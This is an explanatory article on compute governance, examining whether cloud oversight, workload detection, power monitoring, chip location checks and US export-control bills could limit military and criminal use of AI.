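# Whether Tying AI to Physical Hardware Could Limit Its Military and Criminal Use

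## What it means to tie AI to physical hardware

Tying artificial intelligence (AI) to physical hardware means making the use of a model depend on the machines that run it, so that someone other than the user can monitor, limit or end that use. A finished model is a software file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, send it abroad or keep it even if its maker later wants to withdraw it. The machines, however, are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and most of the powerful ones sit in large buildings that need a great deal of electricity.

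Researchers call the wider idea compute governance. "Compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the hardware that does it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. It is mainly about the largest general-purpose models, and how much of its argument also applies to an army or a criminal gang is a separate question.

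### Files, chips and buildings

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question or photograph, to produce an output, such as an answer or label. During training, the developer passes enormous quantities of data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Using the trained model is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models lag somewhat behind the best closed ones.

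AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips in data centers. Models can also run on edge devices, which are small computers located where the model is used, such as a phone or a drone's onboard computer.

Training a model takes far more compute than answering one question with it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training it takes tens of thousands. Inference, which means running a trained model, still uses most of the world's AI compute because popular services answer so many questions. Amazon's cloud business estimated inference's share at 90 percent. Hardware controls are therefore most effective on anyone who trains a large model or serves one to millions of people.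 They are much less effective on someone who needs only a single copy, which may be enough for a military unit or a fraud gang.

Algorithms and model weights are hard to control because they can be copied. Once someone has published them, taking down the original does not remove the copies. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, has a finite capacity, so while one person is using it, another cannot, and whoever houses it can unplug the network cable.

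### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that data, algorithms and trained models are much less so.

Large AI installations are easier to detect because of their size. One example is an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s. Each server of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so its 2,500 servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the research group's estimate of the world total as over 15 million H100-equivalents, which need more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly twice what New York City consumes. Large installations require permits and power connections, and most of them show up in satellite images, although an owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial plant.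 Inspectors also cannot tell from a picture of a data center what its chips are computing, or even whether they are doing AI work.

Excludability means that a user must possess a chip or rent time on one, and that whoever possesses the chip can deny others access. In practice, exclusion is imperfect. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is a small part of the world's stock, but it amounts to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026, which is plenty for most military purposes.

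Chips, unlike engineering talent, are also easy to count and grade, so governments can write numerical rules about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule on sales to China, sets thresholds of 21,000 for "total processing performance" (a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. However, these measures are only a proxy for what a model can do, and a worsening one, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year.

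Sastry and colleagues add a concentrated supply chain to these properties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. Chip design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly on chips it designed itself.

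Chip manufacturing remains concentrated in a few companies, especially for components used almost entirely in AI. Three major suppliers make high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three as effectively sold out. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Controls on this memory and packaging would therefore barely affect phones or laptops. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point, reporting that high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023.

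Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the whole approach depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers. By an estimate that Ansari cites, new controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, and chipmaking might not stay concentrated that long.

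Sastry and colleagues themselves write that small-scale uses of compute, "like specialized AI applied to military use", will probably need other approaches, and more time would not remove this limit. The properties they describe are those of large clusters. A targeting program on a drone's own computer runs on a few watts, too little to show up on a power bill.

### Export controls, attestation and trusted execution environments

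Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or users, or require a license for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly targeting China. At first they covered shipping the chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could "access our tech through the cloud", as one congressman put it in a quote in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Its stated reasons include weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and cyber-espionage. "Significant"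 means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 570 chips rated at 21,000 each. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule deletes a control category for model weights that dated from January 2025 and that the government never enforced. For now, US export policy controls chips but not model weights.

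An export control takes effect at the moment of sale. Ansari observes that such rules rely on officials being able to check afterwards where a chip went and who is using it, but provide no way to do so. One possible way is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or what it is running. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 at the factory. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware, the built-in software that operates it, carries a valid signature. It can then send a signed report to a distant party, who verifies the signature. Forging the report would require the key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions that Google uses attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and that many online games use a similar mechanism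 to stop cheating.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Together with attestation, it could let a company prove facts about its work, such as how much compute a training run used, without handing over the model. It could also let a developer send encrypted weights to someone else's machine and have them decrypted only inside the protected part. Ansari judges that proofs about AI workloads still need research, partly because the H100's protection covers jobs on a single chip, while large training runs use thousands of chips.

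Physical tampering is the more serious weakness when the aim is to limit military and criminal use. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. An army or a smuggling ring would be that kind of attacker. Ansari would accept chips that are tamper-evident, meaning interference leaves traces, rather than require tamper-proof chips, on which interference fails. That seems a sensible standard between states that admit inspectors, but it offers little protection against a holder who will never allow an inspection.

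### Where the tie sits and what it does

AI can be tied to hardware in several places. The most familiar is the provider's data center, where the company that runs the machines can stop answering the requests customers send over a network. The tie can also be in the chip, through what O'Gara and colleagues call hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in AI hardware or its firmware that serve a policy goal. These mechanisms stay with the chip when it is sold. A developer can also bind a particular model to approved machines, which protects that model's weights but doesn't restrict what else the machines run. Finally, the tie can be in a weapon or other device that contains the model, and the manufacturer or the supplying government may keep some control over it after delivery.

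In each place the tie can monitor use, restrict it or switch it off. The table gives an illustration of each.

| What the AI depends on | Monitor | Restrict | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's data center | Record who rents how many chips | Refuse a customer or cap the hours | Suspend the account |
| A chip | Check its location | Limit its speed or its links to other chips | Let its operating license lapse |
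| An approved machine for one model | Log each machine that loads the weights | Give the decryption key only to listed machines | Withhold the key at the next start |
| A weapon or other device | Report its position and use | Confine it to an area or an authorized user | Disable it by remote command |

Some of these are much closer to ready than others. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones available today mostly rely on monitoring or on administrative steps, such as suspending a cloud customer or refusing an export license. Off-switches inside the chip still need research and development. The press tends to call all of these a "kill switch". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* applies the label both to company procedures for halting a misbehaving program and to the CNAS proposal for licensed chips. It concedes that "there's no single plug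 to pull" for a strong system spread over many computers.

### The argument in four premises

The case for limiting military and criminal AI through hardware comes down to four claims:

1. The harmful use needs hardware that someone can control.
2. Someone can find that hardware and watch it.
3. Someone can stop it against the will of whoever holds it.
4. Some party is both entitled and willing to stop it.

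The argument holds only if all of its premises are true. Consider a gang that uses a language model to write fraudulent messages. If a small open-weight model on a gaming computer does the job well enough, the first premise is false, and controls on data centers won't stop the gang. If the gang needs a larger model and rents chips to run it, the provider has to distinguish the gang's account from those of ordinary marketing firms that also produce messages in bulk. If it can't, the second premise fails. If the gang instead runs the model on smuggled chips in a warehouse, and the police in another country learn the address, they can intervene remotely only if the chips contain a working off-switch that the gang cannot remove. Even then, somebody with the authority to use the switch must decide to do so, which may not happen if the warehouse is in a country whose government protects the gang.

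## Cutting off users at the data center

A cloud provider can already cut off a customer's use of AI without any new chip design, because it keeps physical control of the hardware it rents out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments build on this power by having providers keep records on their largest AI customers, check what those customers are doing and cut off the ones who break the rules, much as banks do under money-laundering law. The proposal is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and most of its tools work best on customers who rent thousands of chips.

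The effect of a suspension depends on what the customer was renting. A company that sells access to its own closed model keeps the weights, so a suspended user loses the model as well as the machines. The company can usually see the user's requests too, which may show what the user is trying to do. A company that rents out bare machines normally can't look at the customer's code or data, and a suspended customer who has kept a copy of the weights can load them somewhere else.

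### From sign-up to suspension

The process starts with a know-your-customer check, where the provider establishes who the customer is and what the service is for. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues point out that customers can fake much of this. For the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model, they suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a customer and its ultimate owners. That would be far too expensive for thousands of small accounts. It also wouldn't stop a criminal from using an account stolen from someone who passed the check.

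Billing records come next. Providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so they know how many chips a customer had, of what type and for how long. From this they can estimate the amount of computation:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed actually reached

Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The total is an upper limit on the computation used for any single job, since the customer may have divided it among several. Customers can hardly falsify it, because the provider keeps the records. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that US rules once used, would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. At the same speed, a customer who rents 100 H100s for a month uses about 1/1,800 of that computation. Those 100 chips are enough to run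 a large model, but a rule with this threshold would not apply to the customer.

The provider can then look for signs of what kind of work is running. An order for tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them suggests large-scale training. Large training runs also tend to keep the chips evenly busy for weeks and produce regular traffic between machines but little traffic with the internet. All six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed said that companies often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. Heim and colleagues propose a process in which the customer declares what it intends to run, software compares the declaration with the signals, and staff follow up on unclear cases.

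If the provider finds a violation, it can limit how many chips the customer can use, shut down one job or close the account. Heim and colleagues rate account closure as "highly feasible" and already in wide use, and some providers have withdrawn service from armed forces. Providers can't yet disable one model across all their rented machines, because they would have to inspect customers' code and data to find it. Governments can also act through the provider. Asterisk magazine cites the precedent of Silk Road, a dark-web market for illegal goods. The government found the data centers that hosted it and forced them to take it down.

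### Recognizing AI training

Heim and colleagues report that software has reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari describes the same figure as accuracy "in identifying AI training", but the underlying experiment measured something narrower.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labeled 3,430 jobs on a research cluster, using ten families of neural networks for images, language and graphs. They recorded seven kinds of readings from each chip, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw. Their best software identified the network from about a minute of readings with a score of 93 percent. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, scored above 95 percent using summaries of each whole job.

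All of these jobs were deep learning, so the software was only distinguishing one neural network from another. Nobody tested whether it could distinguish AI from a weather simulation, and nobody tried to disguise a job. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split their data by chip rather than by job, so readings from a single job could end up in both the training and test sets, which would make the task easier than it is in practice.

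Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings that chips already produce can reveal AI training. Their 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the classifier in response. It detected an average of 95.2 percent of training under new disguises, and at least 99.6 percent when the training ran on several chips at once. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings.

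Detection should hold up fairly well because, for the same data, training takes about three times as much computation as inference. An evader can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it. The results depend on genuine readings, which a provider can ensure when the suspect is a tenant who controls only the software on a rented machine. When the suspect runs the data center, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet.

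False alarms are a problem even when no one fakes the readings. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the readings from work other than training. If the same rate held for whole jobs, a provider with 10,000 such jobs would get around 300 false alarms. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

A more basic difficulty in detecting military and criminal use is that these classifiers identify a type of computation, not its purpose, and better accuracy won't fix this. Training a model to find tanks in photographs can look the same as training one to find tumors, and a gang that uses a finished model to write fraudulent messages is running ordinary inference. Classification is useful here mainly for checking what customers declare. For example, a provider would have reason to question a customer that claims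 to be a film studio but is training a large language model.

### What power use can and cannot show

Electricity meters offer another source of evidence, and they don't depend on the customer's software. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, or about as much as 80,000 households use. Smaller runs are harder to spot. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation or a financial model could draw the same, so a building's total consumption isn't enough to identify AI.

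*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether fine measurements of a chip's current can reveal hidden training. A sensor clamped to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the study covered only one chip and a small model, and the method depends on clean recordings of permitted work. If someone runs training while the inspector is making those recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign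 of trouble.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on many factors, many of which the operator controls, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, divided by the most that the machine could do in the declared number format. For Nvidia A100 chips, they calculated a worst case of β = 1.16. The value can exceed one because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip handles faster. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but they also found a schedule that achieved a β of at least 0.41. Giving the inspector extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under known conditions, reduced β to 0.059,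 or about 6 percent of capacity.

A cloud provider has little need for such estimates, since it has its own billing records. The estimates matter more to an outsider who doesn't trust the operator, such as a treaty inspector.

### The law in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the main US attempt to give providers a formal role. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of very large clusters, with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, had to report the clusters' existence and location. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

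In early 2024, the department proposed an identity rule covering every foreign customer of a US provider, not just large AI users. Critics objected that it would do little against cyberattackers and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of US companies. The government could have made providers cut off foreign customers, but only those with a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues note that the order didn't let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and the power didn't extend to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the identity rule.

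Since then, similar checks have come mainly through export controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes the supply of chips to a data center depend on who its large customers are, which gives operators a strong reason to find out where those customers are based. But the rule still works through the sale of the chips, and its threshold of about 570 chips leaves out small customers.

Controlling the rental itself is legally harder. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. The office of Senator McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, said that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no authority to require a license" for remote use (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would give the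 bureau that authority where remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

The Senate has been slower. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Even a broader version would target foreign adversaries and do little about a domestic fraud gang.

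### Customers who split their work, move or buy their own machines

A customer can stay below a reporting threshold by dividing the work among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold slightly above the compute used for current models, a developer of the next generation would have to spread the work over more than ten providers with enough chips, which is hard to do unnoticed. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to a central body under anonymous customer identifiers, so that the body can add up each customer's jobs across providers. The proposal assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them check identities and share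 reports, which today they do only partly.

They measure success by delay. If an evader needs three years or more for a training run that normally takes about 100 days, they consider the system effectively safe, because the leading models will have advanced by then. That standard makes sense for a race at the frontier, but it helps little if a three-year-old model is good enough for an army or a gang. The assumption that there are only a few large hosts may also become less accurate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new training methods could let developers use scattered hardware instead of large data centers.

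Customers can also move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues suggest creating an international body modeled on the one that coordinates anti-money-laundering standards, and perhaps making access to advanced chips conditional on joining. They concede that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in chipmaking.

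Privately owned machines are a harder case because no independent provider can refuse service. A company that runs its own data center would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues propose inspections and protection for whistleblowers, which might work on a company that obeys the law. But a foreign army has no reason to let inspectors into its own data center, and a gang with a few chips won't report them.

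The remaining objection is that monitoring intrudes on lawful users. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already hold most of the necessary data for billing, and that checks can be done without inspecting customers' code. Foreign customers may still worry about where the records go. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues would also limit the checks to the few companies that use compute on a frontier scale. This would exempt universities and small businesses, but also a gang that rents 100 chips. Any rule that covered the gang would have to cover the universities and small businesses too.

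## Checking where AI chips are

Location verification means checking that an AI chip is where its buyer said it would be. A cloud provider knows where its own machines are, but a government that licenses a chip's export usually has to rely on what the buyer says, because the chip may change hands several times and end up in a country the license didn't cover. Location verification applies to chips owned outright, which no cloud provider can cut off. The most promising version needs only a network connection and an accurate clock.

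### The scale of smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares this with his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Huang told the committee he "regretfully" believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and described a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages".

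Some known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report about a market vendor who was arranging a shipment in Shenzhen worth over $100 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. At a few dozen chips per copy, those chips could run more than 100 copies of a large model.

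The total amount of smuggling is much less certain than the individual cases. The estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 comes from a statistical model, not a count. Criminal indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but these only set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner that to estimate the total, researchers have to assume how much smuggling nobody has detected. The total would be twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 percent is.

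Feldgoise gives two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so US police and customs officers have few chances to intervene. Second, the designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at each sale.

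The Bureau of Industry and Security uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers to look for diverted chips. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices help only with shipments that officials already suspect, whereas location verification would cover every chip of a given type for as long as it is in use.

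### How a ping limits distance

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the answer takes. For ping-based location verification, a regulator or a chipmaker first sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places. Each check then has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
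3. The landmark stops the clock and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from a machine with that chip's key. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 750 kilometers of the landmark. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which gives a tighter limit of about 500 kilometers. The 750-kilometer limit is safer because no signal can travel faster than light, while the 500-kilometer limit assumes the signal went through fiber the whole way.

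The real distance is usually well below either limit because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 1 of the 5 milliseconds, the true light-speed limit would be 600 kilometers. The verifier can ignore the signing time, since counting it as travel time only raises the limit.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, because the holder can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, that the network is congested, or that the holder is delaying the answer. A 40-millisecond reply, for example, shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometers, which could be almost anywhere in Asia if the landmark were in the middle of the continent. The verifier can deal with ordinary congestion by repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply. It can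 also combine results from several landmarks, since the chip must lie within the distance limit set by each.

This method can enforce export controls more easily than it can track a chip, because the verifier only has to rule out the countries where the chip isn't allowed. Southern China is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in southern China. Taiwan is harder because the strait between it and the mainland is only about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. To rule out the mainland, a landmark in Taiwan would have to be close to the chip and get its reply in under a millisecond.

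IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats these as two separate problems. It judges that a check for restricted countries is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that finding a chip anywhere in the world still has unresolved difficulties. Its comparison of the available technologies explains why it prefers pings even though they are by far the least precise:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
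|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3 to 100 meters | Cheap to fake, and signals may not reach a chip indoors |
| Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 meters | Depends on insecure public equipment and usually needs an added antenna |
| Ping delay | 10 to 1,000 kilometers | Coarse, and needs a well-spread network of secure landmarks |

With satellites or cell towers, equipment on the chip holder's side gathers the signals and reports the result, so a dishonest holder can interfere before the verifier sees anything. With pings, the verifier measures the response time itself. Pings probably need no new hardware in the chip, and IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

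### Keys, registries and silent chips

The procedure depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to another machine, a fast reply would show only that the other machine was near. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype identified chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A real system would have to distinguish among millions of chips.

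Pings are more useful with a chip registry, a central list of each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location. Without one, a regulator can check the location of a chip that responds but doesn't know which chips should be responding. IAPS compares the registry to the lists that mobile networks use to refuse stolen phones. When a phone connects, the network checks its unique number against the list.

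IAPS stresses that pings let owners prove where their chips are, but don't let anyone track a chip without its owner's cooperation. If an owner disconnects a chip, pings can't locate it, but a registry will still show that it should have replied and didn't. A missing reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, since chips also break down, sit in warehouses or run on networks that their owners have isolated for good reasons.

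IAPS concedes that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate ping-based checks, but it expects that combining pings with a registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state parties. The checks would therefore be more useful against commercial smuggling rings, which have to make a profit after paying for the deception, than against armies, which may value the chips enough to pay much more and have government engineers to help.

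### The CSET comparison

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of location verification as a tool for enforcing export controls. They compared five families of methods: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which covers satellite, network and ping-based methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

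Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. This is probably because most of the rejected methods let the chips' owner, the party under suspicion, control the evidence. For example, the owner holds the camera during a video inspection and runs the computers that an inventory tool reports on. An inspector in the room and a landmark with its own clock don't depend on the owner in this way.

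The researchers then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is presumably in large part because software can repeat a ping at almost no cost, while every inspection requires people to travel to a building and match serial numbers.

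The result holds in every scenario, so it doesn't depend on a single guess about smugglers or salaries. But it covers only the cost per chip found, not how many chips either method would miss. A ping can show that a chip is not in China, while an inspector can look at the building, talk to the staff and check whether the company there is the one named in the export papers. The CSET researchers recommend using inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

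Feldgoise said that pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. They would help by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that, according to CSET, pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building, so a chip could move from an approved company to a forbidden one across town without failing a check.

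### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

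Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed computer chips during an earlier career in science, cosponsored the House bill. In an interview with Reuters about plans for such a law, he warned that the United States might one day discover China's military "busy designing weapons using large arrays of chips". His plan at the time would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting up.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and would cover only techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect. A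 year looks achievable for at least some methods, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that governments could introduce in about that time.

The act doesn't necessarily require pings, because the department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, company statements and signals from the chip. This flexibility could make the law much weaker than its supporters expect. If the department accepted inventory reports or company statements alone, it would be relying on the kind of evidence that the CSET researchers considered insecure. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, adds that the act refers to "periodic" audits. Owners can prepare for an audit if they know the date, and Rehman argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

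The bill also limits what a chip can be required to do when it fails a check. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only inside an approved area). The group describes this as an explicit ban on such features, but the clause only prevents the government from using the act to require them. A chipmaker could still choose to install them. Without such a requirement, a diverted chip would normally keep working after it failed the check.

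#### Objections from industry

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes a later interview that Foster gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia's own representatives put nothing in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

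Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only named source for the conversation, so the account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with IAPS's independent conclusion that a software-only check was feasible and cheap, and with Nvidia's later use of reply times in one of its own products. The objection that such a system is "untested" is stronger, because nobody has shown publicly that one keeps working when a capable smuggler tries to defeat it.

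Other critics worry about trust. CSIS asks whether technical controls inside chips can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign customers will keep trusting US technology that contains them. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A ping that reveals only a chip's rough location is much less intrusive than a kill switch, but foreign buyers have to trust that it does nothing more unless outsiders can examine the software.

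#### Progress through Congress

The Chip Security Act was one of several chip bills that moved through Congress in 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks got a different one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. That act restricts sales of the most powerful chips. In mid-November, lawmakers were still only considering the Chip Security Act, along with two other chip bills, for the defense package. Inclusion matters because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

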